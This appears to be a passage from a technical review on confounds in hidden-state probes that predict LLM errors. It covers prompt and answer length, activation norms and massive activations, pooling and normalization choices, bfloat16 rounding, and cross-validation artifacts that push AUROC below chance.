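Length can also predict errors when the labels are sound. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty estimators on finished answers from three models. In RAGTruth, one of its four datasets, human annotators marked unsupported passages. For Llama-2-13B, the share of answers with at least one such passage rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

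This rise can occur even if the labels are correct and the claims in long answers are as reliable as those in short ones. If every claim had an independent 10% chance of being unsupported, 27% of answers with 3 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim, compared with 85% of answers with 18 claims.

Agnimo and colleagues divided the RAGTruth answers into five groups by length and scored each group separately to find out which estimators measure more than length.

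| Estimator | Model | All answers | Within length groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | Llama-2-13B | 0.75 | 0.54–0.57 (range not specific to this model) |
| Probability of the whole answer | Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Probability of the whole answer | Llama-2-13B | 0.63 | near or below 0.5 |
| AttentionScore (based on attention weights) | Llama-2-13B | 0.69 | 0.50–0.77 |

For Mistral, the probability of the answer stays informative among answers of similar length, so length can't account for its whole score. For Llama-2-13B, it is almost uninformative among such answers. An estimator that passes a length check on one model may therefore still measure little besides length on another.

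How well length predicts errors also depends on the task. The number of tokens scored about 0.50 on long biographical and encyclopedic answers. On questions about nonexistent things, it scored 0.87 for Llama-2-13B, as high as any estimator based on the model's internals. The correct response to these questions is to decline, and a refusal is probably shorter than an invented description.

### Four ways to control for length

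A researcher can compare the probe with length, change the examples, change which pairs count, or change the probe's input.

| Control | What it changes | What length can still contribute | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only baseline | nothing | everything | doesn't show how much of the probe's score comes from length |
| Matching by length bin | the set of examples | differences inside a bin | discards examples |
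| Scoring within bins | the pairs that count toward AUROC | differences inside a bin | small bins give noisy scores |
| Residualization | the probe's input | curved effects | removes anything else that rises with length |

If a model makes errors on 30 of 100 short prompts and 70 of 100 long ones, a baseline that uses only whether a prompt is short or long has an AUROC of 0.70. A probe with the same AUROC could be detecting prompt length or something else. Comparing a classifier fitted on length alone with one fitted on length plus the probe's score would show how much the probe adds.

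Matching keeps equal numbers of errors and correct answers in each bin. In the example, it keeps 30 of each among the short prompts and 30 of each among the long ones, or 120 of the 200 prompts. Length alone then scores 0.50. If the researcher also trains the probe on the matched prompts, learning the difference between bins doesn't help it predict errors.

Scoring within bins keeps all 200 prompts but compares each error only with correct answers from its own bin, which leaves 4,200 of the 10,000 possible pairs. This works with an already trained probe, but that probe may rely heavily on length, so a low score within bins doesn't show that the hidden state lacks other information. Wide bins also leave some length signal, which is one reason token count still scored up to 0.57 within the groups used by Agnimo and colleagues.

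Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, show that length matching can work well on finished answers. They had four models answer questions from retrieved text and also write versions with a deliberate unsupported change, such as a different name or date. Matching the two kinds by word count left 746 to 2,208 answers for each combination of model and dataset. On these, a length-only classifier scored 0.500 to 0.530, while perplexity scored 0.81 to 0.91.

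So uncertainty can detect errors that length can't. But a deliberate change to a detail in the retrieved text is probably easier to detect than a model's own mistake. On RAGTruth, the average for perplexity was only 0.584.

Residualization is attractive for small datasets because it keeps all the examples and reduces the effect of prompt length on the probe's input. But with few examples, the fitted lines are uncertain, and the correction can push a score below 0.5.

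### When a control removes real difficulty

A coding task with more requirements usually takes more words to describe and is harder to solve. If the hidden state represents that difficulty, most controls for prompt length will remove part of the difficulty signal along with the length artifact.

Suppose a probe measures only difficulty, not length, and has an AUROC of 0.80. If difficulty and prompt length have a correlation r of 0.6, residualization lowers the AUROC to about 0.75, because it multiplies z, the inverse normal transform of the AUROC, by √(1 − r²) = 0.8. Matching and scoring within bins have a similar effect, because they remove the differences in difficulty between short and long prompts. Of these methods, only comparison with a length-only baseline leaves the probe's AUROC unchanged.

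Whether to control for prompt length depends on why length predicts errors. If the harder of two datasets merely has wordier instructions, length will stop predicting errors once all prompts use the same instructions, so a control should remove its effect. If long tasks fail because they contain more steps, length will probably still predict errors in deployment, and an operator benefits from a score that includes its effect.

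Answer length needs different treatment from prompt length. If the grading rule causes the link between answer length and errors, the rule needs to be fixed, because correcting for prompt length can't repair the labels. Predictions can be scored within bins of answer length afterwards, but this can also remove real signal. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that a model that starts with a mistake tends to add more text to stay coherent. In that case, a long answer is partly a result of the initial mistake, and comparing only answers of equal length hides some of the errors that a good early warning would predict.

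Kazei deliberately controlled for real difficulty when he compared the probe with prompt features. His three groups of questions had correct-answer rates of 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%, and the baseline was given each question's group. He calls this baseline a "difficulty oracle" because beating it requires a signal about individual questions. The hidden state may still encode difficulty even though the probe's lead for Qwen was small, because the baseline already had most of that information.

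## When activation norm misleads a probe and when it informs one

Prompt length can also affect a probe through the norm of the hidden states. A probe on raw states responds to their norm as well as their direction, and the norm depends heavily on the layer, the token's position and the pooling rule. But the norm may also carry information about the upcoming answer, so discarding it isn't necessarily right.

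### Why norms differ between layers and tokens

Norms tend to grow with depth because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If 28 layers each add a vector of norm 10, the sum has a norm of about 53 if the vectors point in unrelated directions and 280 if they all point the same way. Most current models normalize a layer's input before using it, so a layer works much the same however large the sum is, and nothing forces the sum to stay small.

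Shin (2026), in *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models*, measured norms at the last token of 36 prompts in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The starting vectors all had norms below 1.11. In one model, the median norm was 40.8 at layer 7 and 547.3 at layer 28. In the other two, it was 19.0 and 28.1 at layer 24. A norm of 40 is therefore small in one model and large in another, and comparisons make sense only within one layer of one model.

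Tokens in the same prompt can differ even more. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an entry of a hidden state massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. Such entries occur in a few fixed dimensions and on a few tokens. The table gives the two largest magnitudes at one layer of each model.

| Model | Largest entries | Median entry | Tokens with massive activations |
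|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | the first token, and the first period or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | the first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | the first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

In LLaMA2-13B, these two entries alone give the first token a norm of 1,486. If the other entries follow a bell curve with the median shown, an ordinary token has a norm of about 42.

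Massive activations hardly change with the text. Across 100 text sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-13B averaged 1,277.5 in magnitude, with a standard deviation of 14.6. The model's accuracy on five benchmarks stayed at 71.9% when Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, but fell to 37.5% when they set them to zero. The model depends on these values, but they contain almost no information about the particular prompt.

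Massive activations are also present in most of the layers where researchers train probes. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them in Qwen3-4B to the feed-forward part of layer 7, where the first token's norm jumps. The token's norm and direction then stay almost the same through the middle layers, even when the input changes.

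Reading only the last prompt token avoids most of this variation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measures how much norms vary three quarters of the way through the layers of seven models. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average norm for three of those models.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens |
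|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% |

Gemma's last-token norms vary far more than those of the other two models. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest this is because of where Gemma applies normalization inside each layer.

### How one token turns the mean into a measure of length

Suppose the first token has a norm of 1,000 in a fixed direction u, and the other tokens contribute almost nothing in that direction. In the mean of T tokens, the component along u is

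1,000 / T

which is 50 for a prompt of 20 tokens and 10 for a prompt of 100. A linear probe can read this component directly. If longer prompts fail more often, training will give u a negative weight, and the predicted risk will rise with length. A probe that used nothing else would rank prompts exactly by length, so its AUROC would equal that of a length-only baseline.

The next table compares this component with the rest of the mean, assuming that the other tokens have norms of 40 and point in unrelated directions. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the mean and u, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.

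| Tokens | Component along u | Norm of the rest of the mean | Cosine with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 8.7 | 0.985 |
| 50 | 20 | 5.6 | 0.963 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.929 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.8 | 0.871 |

The first token contributes more to the mean than the rest of the prompt does at every length shown. The first principal component of such means would probably reflect prompt length, because the prompts differ most along u.

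Leaving out the first token reduces the mean's component along u to about zero at every length and hardly changes the rest of the mean (its norm goes from 8.7 to 9.2 at 20 tokens). If every prompt starts with the same template token, the probe loses no information about the question, because that token can attend only to itself and so has the same state in every prompt, apart from rounding.

This remedy isn't enough for every model. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or line break also has massive activations, and its contribution to the mean also shrinks as the prompt gets longer. In Mixtral, several tokens can have them, so the mean partly measures the share of the prompt made up of punctuation and words such as "and". A more general rule is to leave out any token whose norm is more than, say, ten times the median in its prompt. Another option is to delete the affected dimensions, which number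 2 of 5,120 in LLaMA2-13B.

With sum pooling, the component along u is instead 1,000 at every length, so the probe's constant b can absorb it. Max pooling also gives a constant value in a dimension where the first token has a huge positive entry, but that dimension then gives the probe no information about the other tokens. With attention pooling, the first token can get nearly all the weight or almost none, depending on the sign of q · h.

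The artifact can't have helped Miftakhova and Zaytsev's mean-pooled probes much on their three main datasets, because length alone scored only 0.50 to 0.60 there. If the mean included the first token, the artifact could still have made training harder, since a large component with little predictive value would have dominated the input.

### Joining the states of several layers

Some detectors join the hidden states of several layers into one long vector, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu did with four layers. If the layers have very different norms, the joined vector mostly reflects the layer with the largest norm.

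In one model, Shin measured norms of 40.8 at layer 7 and 547.3 at layer 28, a ratio of 13.4. When the two layers are joined into one vector, their squared distances add. If prompts differ by the same percentage at both layers, layer 28 therefore contributes 13.4² ≈ 180 times as much as layer 7, or 99.4% of the total.

- A method based on distances, such as nearest neighbors, almost ignores layer 7.
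- Principal components that cover 95% of the variance may leave out layer 7 entirely.
- A probe with a penalty on squared weights needs weights 13.4 times as large to get the same effect from layer 7, and pays 180 times the penalty for them.

A linear probe trained to convergence without a penalty could compensate for the difference in scale. But a probe usually needs some penalty when there are more dimensions than examples, which is common after joining layers.

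Scaling the whole joined vector to unit length wouldn't help, because it leaves the ratio between the layers' norms unchanged. The researcher needs to scale each layer separately before joining them. Alternatively, the researcher can train a probe on each layer and combine their outputs, so that a layer's raw norm no longer determines its influence. Lee and colleagues averaged the predicted risks, while Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, used a learned weight for each layer's score.

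### Three kinds of normalization

Scaling to unit length divides each vector by its own norm:

u = h / ‖h‖

Standardizing works on each dimension separately. It subtracts the average of that dimension over the training prompts and divides by the standard deviation:

zⱼ = (hⱼ − averageⱼ) / SDⱼ

A model's own normalization, in the common form called RMSNorm, divides a vector by the typical size of its entries and then multiplies each dimension by a weight gⱼ that the model learned in training:

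RMSNorm(h)ⱼ = gⱼ · hⱼ / √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all the weights gⱼ are 1, the result is almost exactly the unit-length vector multiplied by √d.

Suppose two prompts have the hidden states (3, 4) and (6, 8), which differ only in norm. Scaling each state to unit length turns both into (0.6, 0.8), and RMSNorm also makes them identical. Standardizing each coordinate across the two prompts turns the states into (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so a probe can still tell them apart by their original norm.

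| Method | What it removes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Unit length | differences in norm between prompts | direction, including the dominance of massive entries |
| Standardizing | differences in scale between dimensions | differences in norm between prompts |
| RMSNorm | differences in norm between prompts | direction, with some dimensions strengthened and others weakened |

None of the three reliably removes information about prompt length. In the first-token example, the mean scaled to unit norm has a component along u of 0.985 at 20 tokens and 0.929 at 100 (cosine column). The random part of the mean changes this component very little, so a linear probe can still rank the prompts by length. Standardizing stops the component from outweighing the others but doesn't change how it ranks the prompts.

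Scaling every token vector to unit norm before averaging also fails to remove the length signal. The first token then contributes 1/T along u, which is 0.05 at 20 tokens and 0.01 at 100. With 4,096 dimensions, the other tokens add random variation in that direction of about 0.003 at 20 tokens and 0.002 at 100. The length signal is a much smaller part of the whole vector than before, but it is still easy to separate from noise.

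A researcher should therefore exclude tokens with massive activations, then pool, then normalize. Scaling each vector to unit norm and then standardizing each dimension is a sensible combination, because the first step removes the norm and the second keeps a few large dimensions from dominating. These steps don't remove information about length that the model encodes in the direction of the last prompt token's hidden state. Reducing that information requires a control for length, such as residualization.

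### Probes on direction and on norm

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether probes need the norm by training linear probes on the raw state, on the same state scaled to unit length, and on the norm alone. The targets were truthfulness in TruthfulQA, positive sentiment in two sets of reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), and toxicity in online comments. These are properties of text the model reads, not the model's own errors. The table gives accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

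| Dataset | Raw state | Unit length | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| SST-2 | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| CivilComments | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 88.4% | 47.9% |

Probes on unit-length states kept nearly all their accuracy, and Aparin and Gaintseva report the same pattern for all seven models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, the raw and unit-length probes both reached 70.1%. The norm alone reached 57.9%, which is less clearly at chance level.

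The similar probe performance on raw and unit-length states is stronger evidence that norm matters little in Gemma than in the Llama and Qwen models. If last-token norms vary by only 7% or 8%, as they do in Llama and Qwen, dividing by them is almost the same as dividing every state by one constant, which barely affects a linear probe. Gemma's norms vary by more than 50%, yet normalization still hardly reduced probe performance.

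The norm-only probe is linear in a single number, so it can predict errors above a threshold or below it, but it can't learn that errors are common at both extremes. A mean over all prompt tokens might give different results, since the norm of that mean depends on length and on the first token.

### Evidence that norm can be informative

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, argue that the norm indicates how intensively a model is reasoning. They found that late-layer states, compared token by token, had larger norms when a model reasoned step by step than when it answered directly. All of these states come from text the model was generating, so the result doesn't show whether the norm can predict an error before the model starts generating.

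They also trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer and identified directions that were more active during reasoning. In four models, the activity of these directions across layers had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the norm. Part of that correlation is probably automatic, because both quantities rise with depth and a larger state usually has a larger component along any direction that contributes to it.

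In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues shrank high-norm states in the last quarter of the layers to a tenth of their size. This lowered benchmark scores much more than shrinking randomly chosen states did, and they conclude that reasoning depends on the high-norm states. But those states may have included tokens with massive activations, and shrinking these would probably lower scores even if norm had nothing to do with reasoning.

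Their method for choosing among several responses is the most relevant to errors. It gives each response a score and selects the highest:

S = sum of ‖h(ℓ, t)‖ over all output tokens t and all layers ℓ from L/3 to L

The selected responses were better than the average candidate, but S is a sum over tokens, so it grows with the length of the response. At one layer, a response of 1,000 tokens with an average norm of 150 contributes 150,000, while one of 500 tokens with an average norm of 200 contributes 100,000. The longer response scores higher even though its average norm is lower. Comparing selection by S with choosing the longest response would show how much the norm adds.

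Models tend to write more on hard problems, so the same issue affects Zhang and colleagues' finding that total norms are higher on difficult benchmarks such as AIME. They caution that the norm measures the intensity of deliberation, not factual correctness.

In the one result from before the answer, Cheang and colleagues found lower norms at the subject's name in early layers for unassociated hallucinations, the errors in which the model seems to have no facts about the name. This fits the lookup account, since an unfamiliar name may trigger weaker outputs from the layers that process it. But rare names also tend to consist of different kinds of tokens than common ones, which could affect the norm without any failed lookup.

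A small difference in norm can predict errors if norms otherwise vary little. Suppose that prompts leading to errors have norms 5% lower on average, and that norms within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8%, as at the last prompt token of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The norm alone would then predict errors with an AUROC of 0.67. With a standard deviation of 52.7%, as in Gemma, the AUROC would be only 0.53.

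### When rounding erased a probe's signal

Large numbers can also make a probe fail purely because of how the arithmetic is done. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used hidden states from the prompt and the reasoning that followed to predict whether a reasoning model's final response would be harmful. In an earlier version of the paper, their probes on average-pooled states scored near chance because of the number format they used to run them.

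The format was bfloat16, which saves memory by storing numbers coarsely. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that bfloat16 keeps only 7 bits for the digits of a number, which leaves 128 steps between one power of two and the next. The steps are 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048, and 64 apart between 8,192 and 16,384.

The probes computed one score for "harmful" and one for "harmless", and the difference between them decided the prediction. Each score contained a term of roughly 1,000 to 10,000, while the difference was only about 1. In bfloat16, predictions from such scores depend mostly on rounding. For example, scores of 2,003.4 and 2,001.9 both become 2,000, which erases the difference of 1.5. Scores of 2,004.5 and 2,003.5 become 2,008 and 2,000, so a difference of 1 turns into 8.

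Chrabąszcz and colleagues switched to float32, a more precise format, without changing the hidden states or the pooling rule. Average pooling then reached AUROCs of 0.785 to 0.974 across seven models and four kinds of training data. Its mean AUROC was 0.913, close to max pooling's 0.925. Another remedy would have been to subtract one set of weights and constants from the other before applying them to a state, so that the large terms cancel at full precision.

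Rounding inside the language model is a much smaller problem. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), running 8-billion-parameter models in bfloat16 with a different batch size moved their prompt states by about 1.3% of the states' norm. In *DECK* (2026), a correctness probe on standardized last-layer states, read after the answer, gave essentially the same result whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 4-bit or 16-bit weights. An operator can therefore run the model at low precision, but should compute the probe's score in float32.

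### Two controls to report

A norm-only control trains a classifier on the norm of the same vector the probe uses, with the same data splits. The classifier should be able to learn a curved relation, for example through the logarithm of the norm and its square. For a pooled vector, the study should also report a version that includes prompt length, because the norm of a mean falls as prompts get longer.

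A unit-length control means retraining the probe on h / ‖h‖. Applying the old probe to rescaled vectors isn't enough, because its weights and intercept were fitted to the original scale. Researchers should also reselect the layer and penalty using only the training data, since the best settings may differ after normalization.

| Norm only | Unit length compared with raw | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
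| near 0.5 | equal | the probe relies on direction |
| above 0.5 | equal | the norm predicts errors, but the direction contains the same information |
| above 0.5 | lower | the norm adds information, or an artifact such as length |
| near 0.5 | lower | the norm matters only in combination with direction, or the gap is noise |

A study that uses mean pooling needs to run both controls with and without the tokens that have massive activations. If removing those tokens lowers the raw probe's score, and a length-only baseline scores well, the probe was probably relying on 1/T. A study that uses the last layer should also state whether it took the states before or after the model's final normalization, because normalization removes most of the variation that a norm-only control measures.

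## Why a probe can score below chance

In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher reports that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored an AUROC of 0.462 on factual questions, below the chance level of 0.5. The probe used states from all layers, computed from the prompt before the model generated anything. The post also reports an AUROC of 0.95, but that probe used the state at the first word of the actual answer. The 0.462 is only anecdotal evidence, because nobody has reviewed the post and it gives few details of the prompt-only run.

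If the hidden states contain nothing about the outcome, the probe's scores on new questions are unrelated to the labels. An error and a correct answer are then equally likely to score higher, so the expected AUROC is 0.5. The author suggests that there was no fact to extract because the model had not yet committed to an answer. That could explain why a probe is useless, but not why it does worse than guessing.

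The explanation also fits poorly with evidence that prompt states from Llama 3.1 8B can predict errors. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read at the last token of the question scored 0.80 on TriviaQA for this model.

### Chance

The simplest explanation for 0.462 is sampling noise. The post doesn't give the size of the test set for this run. Its main experiment used 2,559 samples, and a test set of one fifth of those would have about 512. The table gives the standard error at both sizes for a probe with no signal, assuming equal numbers of errors and correct answers.

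| Test items | Standard error | Distance of 0.462 from 0.5 | Chance of a result at least this far from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.026 | 1.5 standard errors | 14% |
| 2,559 | 0.011 | 3.3 standard errors | 0.1% |

A score of 0.462 on 512 items is unremarkable, especially as one of several reported failed attempts. If only a tenth of the 512 answers were wrong, the score's distance from 0.5 would shrink to 0.9 standard errors. If the score came from all 2,559 items, chance alone would be a poor explanation.

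The formula assumes one fixed probe and independent test items. Cross-validation breaks that assumption because the probes for different folds share most of their training data. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018), a brain-imaging paper, cites earlier findings that a binomial test on cross-validated accuracy gives too many significant results, both above and below chance. The 3.3 standard errors could therefore overstate the evidence.

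### A reversed label or score

A sign error turns any AUROC into 1 minus its value. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compute a score that is high for correct answers, so using it as a risk score would give an AUROC of 0.20 instead of 0.80. The same reversal happens if a researcher codes errors as 0 in one file and as 1 in another, or takes the wrong column of a classifier's output.

However, a sign error can't explain a weak result. Reversing the probe's predictions would raise its score only from 0.462 to 0.538, which is still far below what other studies found using hidden states from before the answer.

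Not every low score comes from a sign error. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.411 to 0.497 for three baselines on finished answers, including average token probability and average entropy. The paper interprets these scores as a lack of meaningful signal, but with 500 errors and 500 correct answers, 0.411 would be almost five standard errors below chance, which would indicate a reversed signal. Probability normally falls as entropy rises, so treating high values of both as signs of an error would put one AUROC above 0.5 and the other below it. A single forgotten sign can't explain why both are low.

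### A confound that changes direction

Suppose a probe has learned from its training data that long prompts tend to produce errors, and uses prompt length as its risk score. In the test set, the errors have prompt lengths of 10, 12 and 14, and the correct answers have prompt lengths of 13, 20 and 24. The error has the longer prompt in only one of the nine error-correct pairs (14 against 13), so the AUROC is 1/9, or 0.11. This is below chance because the relation between length and errors is reversed in the test set.

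A small reversal in the relationship between prompt length and error can produce a score like the one in the forum post. Suppose a probe distinguishes only long prompts from short ones and assigns the long ones a higher risk. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, and the error rate is 46.2% for long prompts and 53.8% for short ones, the earlier formula for two groups of questions gives an AUROC of 0.462.

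*Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu, 2019) defines a confounder as a variable that affects the features and whose association with the label differs between the training sample and the population of interest. By that definition, prompt length is not a confounder if the model answers long prompts wrongly as often in use as it did in the probe's training data.

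One experiment measures how vulnerable a classifier is to a confounder by training it on data with an increasingly strong link between the confounder and the label. The measure is how much its AUROC rises on validation data with the same link, and falls on data with the opposite link, compared with a classifier trained on data without the link. The same experiment would work for a probe, with prompt length as the confounder, if there are enough examples to build the biased training sets.

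A probe's predictions may well reverse when it is applied to a new dataset. The text classifiers that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia scored as low as 0.34 on simple arithmetic. The wording that indicates a hard trivia question apparently misled them on arithmetic.

The relation can also reverse between kinds of error. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested statistics that summarize the hidden states of finished answers. For one kind of flawed answer, some AUROCs were far below 0.5, while one of the statistics detected incoherent answers almost perfectly.

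The forum post may offer another example. In a separate experiment, the author nudged hidden states to find the boundary where true answers turn into false ones, and got an AUROC of 0.663. The author then found that the probe had learned to recognize which dataset a question came from, and that it scored below chance within a single domain.

If the probe only recognized which dataset a question came from, it would lose its 0.663 within a domain but still score 0.5, because every pair would be a tie. To score below 0.5, it must use a feature that predicts errors in one direction between domains and in the other direction within them. For example, the domain with the longest questions may have the most errors, while longer questions within that domain are easier because they give more clues. The post gives neither the score within the domain nor the number of questions, so the result could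 also be due to chance.

### Leaving out one example at a time

When researchers have few examples, they sometimes use leave-one-out cross-validation. They train a probe on all examples but one, use it to predict the one left out, repeat this for every example, and compute a single AUROC from all the predictions. This can produce an AUROC of 0, the worst possible score, even when the data contain no signal.

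With 10 errors and 10 correct answers, a probe that has found nothing useful predicts the error rate of its training set.

| Left out | Errors in training | Correct answers in training | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error | 9 | 10 | 9/19 = 0.474 |
| A correct answer | 10 | 9 | 10/19 = 0.526 |

Removing an example shifts the average of the remaining labels away from that example's label. A probe whose predictions follow this average therefore gives every correct answer a higher risk than every error, so the AUROC is 0.

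Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured the effect on random data, where a fair test gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Logistic regression averaged 0.23. Its AUROC was 0 with a strong penalty on large weights and 0.48 with the weakest penalty. Random forests and a nearest-neighbor method, whose predictions stay less close to the average label, both scored 0.48. The datasets had about 250 examples, so leaving one out changed the average training label by only 0.004, but that is enough to lower the AUROC because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

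Larger folds reduce the problem but don't remove it if their class balance varies. When Austin and colleagues left out 100 examples at a time, a predictor that returned the negative of the training average still scored 0.55. A predictor that returned the average itself would therefore score 0.45, close to the forum result. The forum author used a strong penalty in the main experiment, as many probing studies do, because hidden states have many dimensions.

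The remedy is to keep the class balance of the training set constant. For each example left out, Austin and colleagues also remove a random training example with the opposite label. In the example above, every training set then has 9 errors and 9 correct answers, every prediction is 0.5, and the AUROC is 0.5. This correction raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81 on 49 real datasets, each cut to 50 examples. Logistic regression had scored 0 on several of those datasets with ordinary leave-one-out, but it scored at least 0.4 on all of them with the correction.

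Using folds with exactly the same share of errors also solves the problem. Computing the AUROC within each fold and averaging the results works too, because all predictions in a fold come from the same probe. Nested cross-validation doesn't help by itself. In simulations with random data, scores stayed below 0.5 whenever the outer loop left out one example at a time.

### Balanced data in unbalanced folds

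A dataset can be balanced for a confound as a whole and still give misleading results when a probe is cross-validated. Görgen and colleagues show this with a brain-imaging experiment in four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. The measurement depends only on trial order, and is 10 for the first trial of a run and 20 for the second. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, to cancel the effect of order.

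| Run | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 |

Conditions A and B both average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference. Suppose we leave out run 1 and train a classifier on the rest. In the training runs, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. But in run 1, A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The same happens when any other run is left out, so the accuracy is 0%.

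Leaving out two runs at a time, one with each order, gives an accuracy of exactly 50%. Choosing the order at random in each run gives 50% on average, but a single experiment then scores 0%, 75% or 100%.

Probing studies risk the same mistake when they match errors and correct answers by prompt length. Suppose the matched data contain 30 errors and 30 correct answers with long prompts. If one test fold happens to get 8 of these errors and 4 of the correct answers, 22 errors and 26 correct answers remain for training. The probe learns that long prompts are slightly more likely to be answered correctly, but most of those in the test fold are answered incorrectly. Researchers therefore need to match lengths within each fold as well as over the whole dataset.

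### Confound correction outside the training folds

Residualization can also push a score below chance if a researcher fits it on the whole dataset before dividing the data into folds. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) tested this by predicting the sex of 217 people from brain scans while correcting for brain size. With one of two types of scan, every analysis that used the whole-dataset correction scored significantly below chance.

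They then simulated data without any signal. Accuracy fell further below 50% as the confound became more closely related to the label and as the number of features grew. With 1,000 features and a confound that matched the label perfectly, it reached 0%.

The correction causes below-chance scores by making the features less related to the labels than random features would be. In the extreme case, each feature averages exactly 0 among the errors and among the correct answers. Suppose the errors average +0.1 on some feature in three of four equal folds. They must then average −0.3 in the fourth to bring the overall average to 0. A probe trained on the first three folds learns that positive values mean an error, but the errors in the fourth fold mostly have negative values.

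When Snoek and colleagues fitted the correction on the training folds only and applied it to the test fold, accuracy on the simulated data returned to 50%. On the brain scans, accuracy was lower than without a correction but still above chance. Di Cicco fitted his length correction this way, so the problem doesn't affect his result of 0.842. With few examples, a correction fitted within the training folds is imprecise, but it doesn't systematically push scores below 0.5 when the data contain no signal.

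Snoek and colleagues also tried dropping people until brain size and sex were no longer significantly correlated. This biased the score upward, whereas correcting over the whole dataset can lower it, because it tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify. Selecting examples over the whole dataset can therefore inflate a score.

### Anti-learning

Some datasets have a structure that makes ordinary classifiers fail on any example they haven't seen. The standard case is exclusive-or, where the label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

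| Input 1 | Input 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the first row left out, the label in the remaining three is 1 when one input is 0, and 0 when neither is. A linear classifier trained on those three rows associates zeros with the label 1, so it wrongly predicts 1 for the missing row.

In *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets* (2020), Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin extended this to tables with all 256 combinations of eight inputs. They left out one row at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing row. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each input separately, got 0% right. They point out that inverting its predictions would give 100%.

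The inversion works because each table is complete except for the held-out row, which always restores the pattern. A new prompt doesn't complete a table in this way. Each label also covers half the rows, so leaving one row out shifts the class balance, as in the leave-one-out example, which may cause part of the failure. Roadknight and colleagues mention real cases of anti-learning in cancer and yeast data, but it is the last cause to suspect for a probe on hidden states.

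### How to find the cause

These checks go from the quickest to the most laborious, and each one makes the next easier to interpret.

1. **Compute the interval.** Count the errors and correct answers in the test set. If the interval around the score includes 0.5, there may be nothing to explain.
2. **Check the direction.** Score the probe on its own training examples, where a fitted probe should be well above 0.5. If it isn't, a label or score probably has the wrong sign. As a second check, replace the hidden states with the error label itself, which should give an AUROC of 1.
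3. **Score each dataset separately.** Then do the same for each fold. If the score is below 0.5 only when all predictions are pooled, the comparisons between datasets or folds are to blame.
4. **Shuffle the labels.** Rerun the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, a few hundred times with shuffled labels. The average should be 0.5. If it is lower, the procedure itself is biased, as in the leave-one-out example. The spread of these scores also gives a better interval than the formula when the data are cross-validated.
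5. **Run length and norm alone.** Put prompt length, and then activation norm, through the same folds in place of the hidden states. A score below 0.5 points to a reversed confound or to unbalanced folds.
6. **Test one validated layer.** Choose a single layer within the training data and use only the last prompt token.

Shuffling the labels won't reveal whether a confound correction fitted on the whole dataset is causing below-chance scores, because it also removes the link between length and errors that produces them. A better test is to keep the labels, lengths and folds and replace the hidden states with random numbers.

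The controls in step 5 need the same cross-validation as the probe. In the example with four runs, Görgen and colleagues suppose that reaction times also depend only on trial order. A t-test on the reaction times detects no effect, but the cross-validated classifier scores 0% on them, which reveals the problem. They recommend running such checks on the design before collecting data.

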